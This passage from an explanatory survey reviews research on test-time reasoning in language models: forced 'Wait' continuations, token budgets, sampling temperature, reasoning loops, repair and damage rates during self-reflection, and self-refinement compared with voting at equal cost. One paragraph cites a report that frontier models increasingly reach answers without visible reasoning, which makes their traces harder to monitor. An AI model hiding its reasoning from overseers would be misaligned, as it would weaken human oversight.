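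They therefore ran a second version. When the model reached the limit, the software closed the trace, inserted a cue such as "Final Answer", and let the model write a short answer. The table compares the two versions, which were allowed nearly the same total number of tokens.

| Limit on reasoning | AIME, answer must be finished | AIME, answer forced | GPQA-Diamond, answer must be finished | GPQA-Diamond, answer forced |
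|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.6% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 5.6% | 21.7% | 31.3% | 66.8% |
| 16,000 tokens | 34.4% | 45.6% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 65.0% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 77.3% |

On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the apparent gain from a higher token limit shrinks from 74 points to 17 once the model has to answer. On AIME, the gain is still 60 points. Flattening adds at most half a point for each percentage point of questions whose top answer is wrong, so it could not add more than 50 points even if every top answer were wrong at 4,000 tokens. Longer reasoning must therefore have changed which answers the model favours on the AIME problems.

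Even the distilled models that do worse with "Wait" can benefit from another kind of longer reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues cleared the context after 8,000 tokens, kept only the question and about the last 4,000 tokens of the trace, and had the model continue from there. They repeated this as often as needed. Although the models had not been trained for this procedure, mean accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.3% to 37.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 54.4% to 64.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

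With "Wait", the same two models had lost between four and five points. One difference is that "Wait" reopens a solution the model has already finished, while the clearing procedure gives unfinished reasoning more room, so some of the clearing procedure's benefit may come from answers that would otherwise have run out of tokens. The number of extra tokens alone does not determine whether accuracy rises.

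### When more reasoning mainly changes willingness to answer

Longer reasoning has less room to help on questions of fact, because a model either has the information or does not. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without access to outside sources. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Depending on the model, they lengthened reasoning by raising an effort setting, raising a token budget or adding the word "Wait".

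Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting and answered almost the same share of questions correctly. Some gains at low budgets again came from models being able to finish their reasoning. Two Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. The smallest budget had often left their reasoning incomplete.

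Higher effort often changed the rate of wrong answers, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. On SimpleQA, it raised the rate by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Of the new wrong answers, 95.0% were to questions that the model had declined to answer at low effort. For Grok-3 mini, the rate fell by 4.4 percentage points. In 93.1% of the cases where higher effort removed a wrong answer, the model declined to answer instead. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of these changes come from the models' willingness to answer.

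This adds another possible reason for entropy and accuracy to rise together. A model that always answers "I don't know" has zero entropy and zero accuracy. If a longer trace leads it to guess, both rise, even though it has no more information than before. Accuracy alone doesn't show the added wrong answers, because a wrong answer and an honest refusal both score zero. Studies that report wrong answers and refusals separately can detect the shift from refusing to guessing.

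Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on some questions that require no specialist knowledge. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Turning on extended thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26.7 points on questions that invite a naive mistake about physics, and Opus's fell by 20.0 points on questions that depend on the scope of a phrase.

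Those losses are weak evidence, and some could be chance, because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which implies three runs. A loss of 26.7 points is four answers out of 15, which fits three runs of five questions. The overall gains are more informative but modest.

### Raising the temperature alone

Raising the temperature is the closest thing to the missing control, because it makes a model's choices more random without asking for more reasoning. It does not exactly flatten the distribution over final answers, though. If randomness alone could produce the gains from "Wait", mean accuracy should often rise with temperature.

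An early study, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024), found no statistically significant change in overall accuracy for any of nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, as temperature rose from 0 to 1. Each model answered each multiple-choice question ten times at every temperature, in steps of 0.1. Accuracy fell slightly for most of them. A larger test of GPT-3.5, with 1,000 questions, also found no significant change (p = 0.40). Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's text soon became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

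Renze and Guven found significant differences between temperatures on two of the ten exams that made up the larger test. These differences arose because a model at temperature 0 tends to get a question right every time or never, while at higher temperatures it gets some questions right part of the time. Accuracy on individual problems changed considerably, but the average stayed about the same. Added randomness can thus help on some questions and hurt on others without improving the score.

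Temperature experiments on reasoning models are a closer comparison with the experiments on "Wait". In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,024 traces per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one trace at temperature 0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they report that mean accuracy was nearly identical across temperatures on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and social reasoning, while the entropy of its next-token predictions, averaged over the trace, rose with temperature.

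In this experiment, more randomness did not raise the mean. That makes Ghosal and colleagues' account less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the models are different and entropy per token is not the same as entropy over answers. The best control would use the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and raise the temperature until answers varied as much as they do after one or two insertions of "Wait".

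Two papers from 2026 extend the pattern to newer models and other tasks. *Blind Men and the Elephant* compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on 1,094 questions that test recall of knowledge. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points, and no change was significant. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* reports that a model's overall accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 points between its best and worst temperatures. Temperature 0 did best in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The study used four temperatures, so that figure would be about 25% if temperature made no difference, which suggests a slight advantage for low temperatures.

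Small accuracy gains at intermediate temperatures should be interpreted cautiously. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems under several prompts and reasoning settings. The model got 49 of 156 answers right at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1. The study attributes the peak to a useful degree of exploration, but the peak is only one correct answer above the result at temperature 0.

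Some models lose accuracy well before their text becomes incoherent. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), ministral-3's accuracy fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1. Two Gemma 4 models barely changed, while all the other models without long reasoning declined.

The harm at high temperatures comes largely from very unlikely tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) compared several rules for discarding such tokens before each draw. With a strict rule called top-nσ, six models averaged 40.2% on recent competition mathematics at temperature 1.3 and 39.6% at temperature 1. With a common, looser rule, which keeps the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, they averaged only 27.4% at temperature 1.3. The strict rule prevented the loss, but the higher temperature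 still brought no clear gain.

### Gains from escaping loops

Raising the temperature increases mean accuracy in some reasoning models. In the study of mechanics and geometry, gpt-oss-20b improved as the temperature went up, provided it used a medium amount of reasoning. Such gains have a more mundane explanation than randomness helping a model reach better answers.

At low temperatures, reasoning models often repeat the same text until they run out of tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found such loops in every model it tested. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and distilled models looped far more than the models whose outputs they were trained on. Most models also looped more on harder AIME problems. In a graph reasoning task, a higher temperature reduced looping and improved accuracy, but it did not correct the weakness that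 had caused the loops. The model still gave too little probability to the step that would make progress, so its traces stayed much longer than necessary.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for a badly compressed version of Qwen3-32B that stores each weight in about 2 bits.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Outputs with loops | 28.8% | 18.0% |
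| Outputs that used up all their tokens | 26.2% | 13.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 10,248 | 7,325 |

At the higher temperature, the share of outputs that finished within the limit rose by 13 points. If a third of these additional outputs were right, they would account for the whole 4.4-point gain in accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model under the same compression stayed at 16–17% at both temperatures, and almost all of its outputs looped or ran out of tokens.

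In such cases, the higher temperature helps by letting more attempts reach an answer, which can explain the gain even if the finished answers are no more varied. Comparisons between temperature 0 and a higher setting should therefore report how many outputs finished.

### More questions solved at least once

Temperature affects pass@k much more than it affects mean accuracy. The older Codex models reached their best pass@100 at a higher temperature than their best pass@1. Wu and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models had close pass@k scores across temperatures when k was small, but the scores differed more as k grew, because a few hard questions had very low success rates that varied with temperature.

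It can therefore help to spread a fixed number of attempts over several temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) uses the term "temperature profile" for the way performance on a single question varies with temperature. For example, a model might solve one question 2% of the time at a low temperature and never at a high one, and solve another question 2% of the time at the high temperature and never at the low one. With 100 attempts per question at either temperature alone, it would solve an average of 0.87 of the two questions at least once. Splitting those attempts evenly between the two temperatures would raise the average to 1.27, while mean accuracy would stay at 1%.

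Wu and colleagues report that combining the samples from all temperatures raised the share of questions solved at least once by 7.3 points, compared with 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6, averaged over the four models and five benchmarks. The gains ranged from 0.8 points for the largest model on MATH-500 to 18.0 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Hi-ToM, a test of social reasoning. However, the combined set contained about twelve times as many samples, so these figures do not separate the effect of varied temperatures from that of more attempts.

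Wu and colleagues ran a control for this on one model and one test. They drew 13,312 samples per question from the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, all at temperature 0.7. Some further questions received a correct final answer, but GPT-5 compared the traces with human solutions and judged the reasoning invalid. After this check, the additional samples had solved nothing new, while varying the temperature had solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.67 points. Wu and colleagues also checked rare successes on AIME 2024 this way, but not those on the other three benchmarks, where lucky guesses may have inflated some of the gains.

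Even a genuine solution found at only one temperature is weak evidence that the question requires that temperature. Wu and colleagues found two correct traces among 1,024 for one question at temperature 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 attempts would contain no success about 14% of the time. With many hard questions and a dozen temperatures, some differences like this will arise by chance.

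## Tracing how answers change during reasoning and revision

A change in mean accuracy is a net figure. A five-point gain can result from five answers in a hundred going from wrong to right, or from thirty doing so while twenty-five go from right to wrong. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording a model's first and later answers to each question and counting the changes in each direction. The first answer may appear partway through a reasoning trace, or it may be a complete response that the model can then revise.

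### Repair and damage

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) set out the arithmetic. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong first answers that become right, and the damage rate d is the share of right first answers that become wrong. Then

net gain = (1 − a)r − ad

Accuracy rises only if the ratio of the repair rate to the damage rate, r/d, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the initial accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time at first, its repair rate must be four times its damage rate for accuracy to stay the same.

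Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It then revises its answers with a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 20%, so it corrects 120 of the 400 wrong answers and makes 120 of the 600 right ones wrong. If it also replaces 100 wrong answers with different wrong ones, 340 answers have changed, but accuracy is still 60%.

If a model draws a second answer independently from the same policy, repairs (wrong answers that become right) and damage (right answers that become wrong) cancel out on average. Each has probability p(1 − p) on a question the model answers correctly with probability p, so this holds for every question, however many answers change. If repairs clearly outnumber damage, the later answers must come from a policy with higher mean accuracy. That policy could still be a flatter version of the old one, because flattening also produces more repairs than damage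 on questions where it makes the right answer more likely.

Some experiments retry only failed answers, so revision cannot damage correct ones. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions for a psychological test, and let them retry only the items that had failed. The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, which implies that retries repaired about 27% of the failed items. But of 120 failed items whose fault the researchers had classified, 97 led to the same kind of fault again. Reflection did little to prevent this. Among the retries that failed, 88.8% repeated the original fault when the model simply tried again, and about 84% did so when it had first written an explanation or advice for itself.

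### The first answer in a reasoning trace

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible final answer, and called the text between two such points a reflection. Human reviewers checked 426 of these points and accepted 94% of them.

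More than 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer they started from, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and made the final answers 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first ones.

An answer that stays the same has neither improved nor become more random, so this leaves little room for either explanation of a gain. The percentages do exaggerate how rarely answers change, because a trace that checks one right answer five times adds five confirmations to the count. The first answer also came after more than half of the tokens in every model, and any mistake that the model corrected before then counts as part of the first try. The results are therefore compatible with the large gains that Qwen3.5-4B made when it had more tokens to reason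 with.

Kang and colleagues also trained two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens the same for each cutoff. Models trained on six-answer traces scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one-answer traces. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3, so training on text with more self-checking improved the models without making them much better at correcting themselves.

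In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the first solution in a trace is usually the best one, because errors lead to more errors as the text grows. They compared the first solution with later ones from five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Their figures imply that when the first solution was wrong, the later ones were right only 1% to 8% of the time. In every comparison, changes from right to wrong were 1.8 to 24 times as common as changes from wrong to right.

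However, the published percentages exclude cases where the first and later solutions were both right. The damage rate is therefore unknown and could be low for a model that usually gets both right. The argument also fits poorly with Kang and colleagues' finding that final answers were slightly better than first answers in all eight models, including Qwen3-8B, which both groups tested. One possible reason is that a model can write out a wrong alternative and still end with its first answer.

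### Shifts of approach and "Aha" moments

The paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to traces in which the model stops, writes something like "Wait", and tries another approach. Many people took these "Aha" moments as signs of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for them in more than a million traces, sampled at many stages of training from three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, and the smallest also on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a shift only if it had both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan.

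About 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.6% of traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.4% of traces without one. Most of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, because shifts were most common in the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and the difference shrank to about 8 points after adjusting for the problem and the temperature. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, but not significantly so after the same adjustment.

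Even the adjusted difference does not show that shifts do harm, since a model may be more likely to change its approach when the first one is failing. To test the effect of reconsidering, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the models again on each question with the same settings, but added a cue to reconsider and think step by step. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose by 8.41 points. The paper's abstract describes triggering shifts under high uncertainty, but this figure covers all 320,000 pairs of answers, including those where the model was confident. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

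| Model and task | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | +5.97 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | −4.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 7.2% | 62.0% | +0.45 |

On mathematics, the smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at almost the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same two rates, but with a first accuracy of 68%, the cue would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. On crosswords, the model lost 62% of its right answers and still gained slightly overall. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it lost right ones, and the cue made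 Llama less accurate.

The cue may help more in uncertain cases simply because more of their first answers are wrong. In a larger set of 464,000 pairs from the smallest model, the cue raised accuracy by 15.38 points in the fifth of cases where the first output had the highest entropy, and by 5.82 points in the rest. The uncertain cases started at 19.7% accuracy and the others at 35.9%. If both groups had the repair and damage rates from the first row of the table, the same arithmetic would give gains of 14.2 and 6.7 points, close to the actual ones.

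The experiment had no control in which the model answered again without the cue. This matters little for the overall gain, because a second draw alone would not have added 8 points. It matters more for the uncertain fifth. The researchers selected those cases because the first output had high entropy, which is partly due to chance, so a second attempt would probably have done better even without the cue.

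The overall gain also does not show whether the cue shifted probability towards right answers, made the answers more varied, or helped the model state an answer within its 750-token limit.

### When reflection can find the error

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a theory of when reconsidering should work. It treats a solution as a series of up to n steps. If the model chooses a correct step with probability at most p each time, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability at most p^n. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, that limit is about 1 in 800.

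In their theory, failed attempts stay in the context, and after each one the model marks one step as wrong. Each mark multiplies that step's relative likelihood by e^(−η), where η is a positive constant, so the model gradually stops choosing it. How much this helps depends on which step the model marks. Ruling out the first wrong step narrows the search far more than ruling out one complete solution, because it removes every solution that starts the same way.

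Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model has a reasonable chance of finding the first wrong step, the number of attempts it needs grows polynomially with n rather than exponentially. This holds even if the model must repeat a mistake several times before it can find it. But reflection has no advantage over starting afresh if the model can't find mistakes in the first half of a solution until it has eliminated all those in the second half. In that case, the chance of getting the first step right does not improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, which is 32,768 attempts when n = 30.

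Some evidence suggests that models correct early errors better while they are still working on their first solution. Jiang, Dong and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that there was a mistake in the early part of its trace. The model corrected the mistake in 67.1% of cases during its first solution, whereas during later solutions it edited the text but kept the same faulty logic in 64.2% of cases.

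The theorem about early errors assumes that the search stops as soon as it reaches a correct solution, so the damage rate is zero. Real models have to recognise a correct answer and keep it. The models in the table did not do this reliably, with damage rates from 17% to 62%.

Wolf and colleagues also measured how likely real reasoning models were to reach the right answer on AIME 2025 problems from different points in a trace. This chance generally rose along traces that ended in success, and stayed low and unsteady along those that failed. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because the chance at any point is an average over everything the model might write next. It therefore has to rise, on average, along traces that succeed. The effect of self-correction is more informative. Passages where the model corrected itself brought both falls and large rises, which suggests that they can change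 which answer it is likely to give, but not always for the better.

### Changed answers and readable answers

Because unreadable answers count as wrong, Chen, Qu and Wang split the total effect of a revision into three parts:

total effect = changed answers + recovered answers − lost answers

The first part is the net gain on questions where both the first and the revised answer are readable. Recovered answers were unreadable at first but are readable and right after revision. Lost answers were right at first but are unreadable after revision. All three are shares of the whole set of questions, so the sum is exact.

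The researchers tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, in 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. They asked each model to review its reasoning and correct any errors. The largest gain was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Changed answers contributed 0.7 points of this gain, and recovered answers contributed 13.8.

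Whether revision appeared to help depended on the prompts and the token limit. With an early set of prompts, models often ran out of tokens while revising, and revision lowered Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score by 6.8 points. With clearer examples, a request for brevity and a higher token limit, revision raised the score by 1.0 point. Changes in how many answers were readable accounted for nearly all of the loss and all of the gain.

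An answer that becomes readable may also have changed, so the researchers ran a further test on 14 of the combinations. They kept the model's existing text, added a short request for the final answer, and allowed the model to choose only from valid letters or digits. Every answer was then readable. For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the effect of revising fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The gap between this effect and the changed-answer effect shrank by 67%, from 13.7 points to 4.5.

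The median closure was 71% across the six combinations that meet the paper's cutoff of at least 8% unreadable first answers, so most of the apparent benefit of revising in these cases came from readability. The paper describes this figure as the median of eight combinations, but its table shows only six that meet the cutoff.

The remaining gap may reflect better reasoning. If a model runs out of tokens before solving a problem, the revision gives it room to finish. The three-part split counts the result as a recovered answer, although the model had no answer to recover. Forcing the model to choose a letter also requires a new prompt, which could change the answer.

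The changed-answer effect is also subject to selection, because it covers only questions with two readable answers, and whether a question has both depends partly on the revision. In a smaller test of two much larger models, changed answers had a net effect of exactly zero in all five comparisons. But in one of them, only 51% of the questions had two readable answers, so that result excludes the other 49%. The researchers also decided which combinations to include after seeing early results.

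Model size seemed to matter where both answers were readable. On three shared tasks, the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their answers, with a net loss of 2 to 5 points in five of six cases. For these models, revising looks more like added randomness than improvement. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters changed at most 3.1% of their answers. The evidence for an effect of size is weak because it comes from only four models. Chen, Qu and Wang note that an exact permutation test on four models cannot produce a p-value below one third.

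### What a written trace can show

Researchers can count changed answers without reading the trace, but they have to interpret it to explain the changes, and annotators disagree about what they see. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on only 20 traces. GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of the human annotators, but pairs of annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper is also inconsistent about how often DeepSeek-R1 changes its approach on MATH-500. The text gives a figure of at most 0.25% of traces, while a table gives about 5%.

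In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition of self-correction, counting any revision of an earlier step or claim. They found it in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from models trained to reason at length, depending on the test. They also sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than traces without it. The earlier adjusted difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B was in the opposite direction. Both the models and the definitions differ, so it is unclear which explains the conflicting results.

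The labels may also be biased. Nyandwi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer when it annotated the traces, which may have influenced what it labelled as good reasoning. On the text-only tests, 99.6% of the responses that it labelled as suitably confident were correct, compared with 20.0% of the others. The researchers warn that such differences are not causal. A model may correct itself more often when it already has most of the solution, in which case self-correction would accompany correct answers without causing them.

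Even an accurate label describes only the text, and a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model reaches an answer before writing it, a researcher who relies on the trace will date the first answer too late and miss any earlier changes to it. Comparing complete answers before and after a revision avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote in between.

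## Comparisons with independent resampling at equal cost

Comparing answers before and after revision can't show whether revising was a good use of computation, only whether it helped. Suppose a model answers a question, then criticises and rewrites its answer three times, for a total of seven calls. If the last answer is more accurate than the first, the criticism may be the reason, but voting among seven independent answers might have worked better. To justify its use of computation, a refinement method therefore has to beat independent answers that use the same number of tokens.

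The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) had three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model debate problems from GSM8K. Debate scored 74.0%, two points more than a single answer at temperature 0. But debate used 2,539 tokens per question, and a vote among independent answers with the same number of tokens scored 79.2%.

Huang and colleagues had earlier found that models often get worse when they try to correct their own reasoning without being told whether it was right. In many reported successes, the procedure had used the correct answer to decide when to stop. According to Verma's *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), Olausson and colleagues (2024) observed that self-repair of programs is often no better than drawing more samples. Wang and colleagues then compared seven strategies on models up to GPT-4, under the same limit of 20 queries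 or 10,000 tokens, and concluded that a simple vote often does best. They used only 100 questions per test and reported no margins of error, so Mirzaei repeated the comparison with more careful statistics.

### Seven methods against a vote

Mirzaei tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four of them on the 7-billion-parameter version, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Each model also wrote 16 independent answers to every question. Mirzaei used random subsets of these answers to estimate the accuracy and token count of a vote among any number of answers up to 16. Each method could then be compared with a vote that used the same average number of tokens. The count included every token the method generated, including critiques that the user never sees.

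| Method | Comparisons | Points above or below the vote | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer at temperature 0 | 6 | −1.5 to +5.7 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve: write a plan, then solve | 4 | −1.7 to +4.9 | 0 |
| Reflexion: retry if the model judges its answer wrong | 4 | −1.5 to +3.9 | 0 |
| Debate among three copies | 4 | −5.6 to −2.3 | 0 |
| Self-Refine: three rounds of critique and rewriting | 6 | −6.3 to −3.6 | 3 |
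| Reflexion with three forced retries | 6 | −10.1 to −4.2 | 4 |
| Model picks the best of eight answers | 6 | −14.1 to −2.4 | 3 |

No method was reliably better than the vote, and methods were reliably worse in ten of the 36 comparisons, after correcting for testing several methods on each model and test. With a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only two of those losses remain reliable. The consistency of the losses is more persuasive than either count, because all 18 comparisons in the last three rows are negative, although Mirzaei chose to group those three methods after seeing the results.

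The raw scores suggest that Self-Refine lost because rewriting brought no overall gain in accuracy, while voting improved accuracy with the same number of tokens. In five of its six comparisons, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer at temperature 0, and in the sixth it scored 2.7 points lower, despite using about five or six times as many tokens. The forced version of Reflexion never beat the single answer and scored up to four points below it.

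Voting raises accuracy through selection alone, so a method could improve every answer and still be less accurate than a vote. Comparing the method with a single answer is a better way to tell whether rewriting improved the policy, and in these experiments there was no improvement by that comparison.

Reflexion's results were better because it retries only when the model, prompted to check its answer, labels it incorrect. The smallest model labeled its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so Reflexion never retried and amounted to a single answer plus a short check. The 3-billion-parameter model labeled its first answer correct on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of MATH-500 questions.

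Some of the vote's advantage came from other methods failing to give a readable answer. Mirzaei limited each call to 1,024 tokens, and on MATH-500 the methods that produce one answer gave no readable answer at least 10% of the time, mostly because the model ran out of tokens. A vote can still produce an answer when some of its samples are cut off. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method and every sample from the 7-billion-parameter model gave a readable answer, letting the model pick among eight answers beat the vote by 2.7 points, whereas on all 150 questions it lost by 2.4. The 109 questions are probably easier than average, so neither figure is clearly the right one. The finding that no method reliably beat the vote depends on including the unfinished answers.

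Counting only generated tokens favours refinement, because it leaves out the tokens a model must reread when it criticises or compares answers. When Mirzaei counted input tokens as well, the largest loss in the table grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Independent answers are also faster to generate, since a computer can produce them all at once, while each rewrite has to wait for the one before.

### The same eight answers, judged or counted

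When two procedures generate different text, it is hard to tell what caused a gap in their accuracy. Mirzaei avoided this problem for one method by comparing two ways of choosing from the same eight answers. The model wrote the answers, read them all and selected one as most likely to be correct. Mirzaei then counted which answer occurred most often.

| Model and test | Average single answer | Model's pick of eight | Most common of the same eight |
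|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting did better in all six cases, although the differences at 7 billion parameters are small enough to be due to chance. The two smaller models were hardly better at picking answers than a random draw. The smallest chose whichever answer came first about three quarters of the time.

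The gap narrows with model size because the larger model usually picks the most common answer. On MATH-500, the smallest model picked a different answer on 55 of the 150 questions, and the largest on 24. When the two answers differed and one of them was right, the model's pick was the right one 9.5% of the time for the smallest model and 33.3% for the largest. Judging beats counting only when that share exceeds one half. Mirzaei notes that a model of about this size can beat a vote if it is trained as a verifier, which suggests that the problem is a lack of training in judging answers.

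### Self-repair as a drug trial

When a program fails its tests, a coding model usually gets to see the failed program and the test output before it tries again. Studies of self-repair often compare this with not retrying, so they credit the feedback with gains that may come only from having another attempt. Verma's main control was therefore blind resampling, in which the model gets the original task again and sees nothing from its earlier attempt.

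Three Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted each of the 378 short programming tasks in MBPP+ once at temperature 0, then retried the tasks they failed up to eight times at temperature 0.8. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the task (blind resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
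| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model seems to gain 12.2 points from test feedback compared with no retries, but it scores 6.1 points lower with feedback than with blind resampling (0.688 against 0.749). Of the 164 tasks that this model failed at first, it solved 46 on retries with feedback and 69 on blind retries.

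The bare notice of failure acts as a second placebo, because it looks like feedback but contains no information about the fault. Comparing it with blind resampling measures the effect of showing a model its own failed program. This lowered the scores of the two smaller models by 6.1 and 6.9 points and that of the largest by about 2. Real test output raised scores by 0 to 2.6 points over the notice, and none of these gains was statistically significant.

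Verma allowed the same number of retries in each condition, so token use differed. For the smallest model, blind resampling used 63,000 output tokens in total and feedback used 129,000. Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens for the other two models, so matching the conditions by tokens would have favoured it further.

Verma calls the score pass@1, but it is a form of pass@k, because a task counts as solved if any of up to nine attempts passes the tests used for scoring. More varied attempts can raise this score, so blind resampling could score higher because its attempts differ more, even if each fresh program is no better than a repaired one. Blind resampling still has a practical advantage for anyone who has good tests and can keep trying.

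### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it when it needs a different approach. Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts and found that 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model could see its own program. Under blind resampling, 2% to 14% were.

A longer prompt alone probably does not explain the loss. In a separate experiment, Verma added two solved examples of other tasks to the prompt, and the number of tasks solved did not change significantly. Asking models to diagnose the fault made retries somewhat less similar to one another and worked at least as well as plain feedback for every model, which fits the anchoring account. For the largest model, however, diagnosis solved only about three more tasks than blind resampling and used two and a half times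 as many output tokens.

The near tie at 7 billion parameters is harder to explain, because the largest model reused its own code about as much as the others did. Verma attributes it to the better model's better first attempts, since sticking to them lowers accuracy less. The experiment also included an uncompressed version of the smallest model and two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. Across all six configurations, the loss from seeing one's own program has a correlation of 0.96 with first-attempt accuracy.

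Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a model that fails fewer tasks has fewer on which a loss is possible. As a share of the tasks each model had failed, the loss is 14% to 18% in the four weakest configurations, even though one of them solved only 20% of tasks at first and the others about 56% to 60%. It falls to 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for the largest Qwen model. Anchoring still seems to hurt stronger models less, but the relationship is weaker than the correlation suggests.

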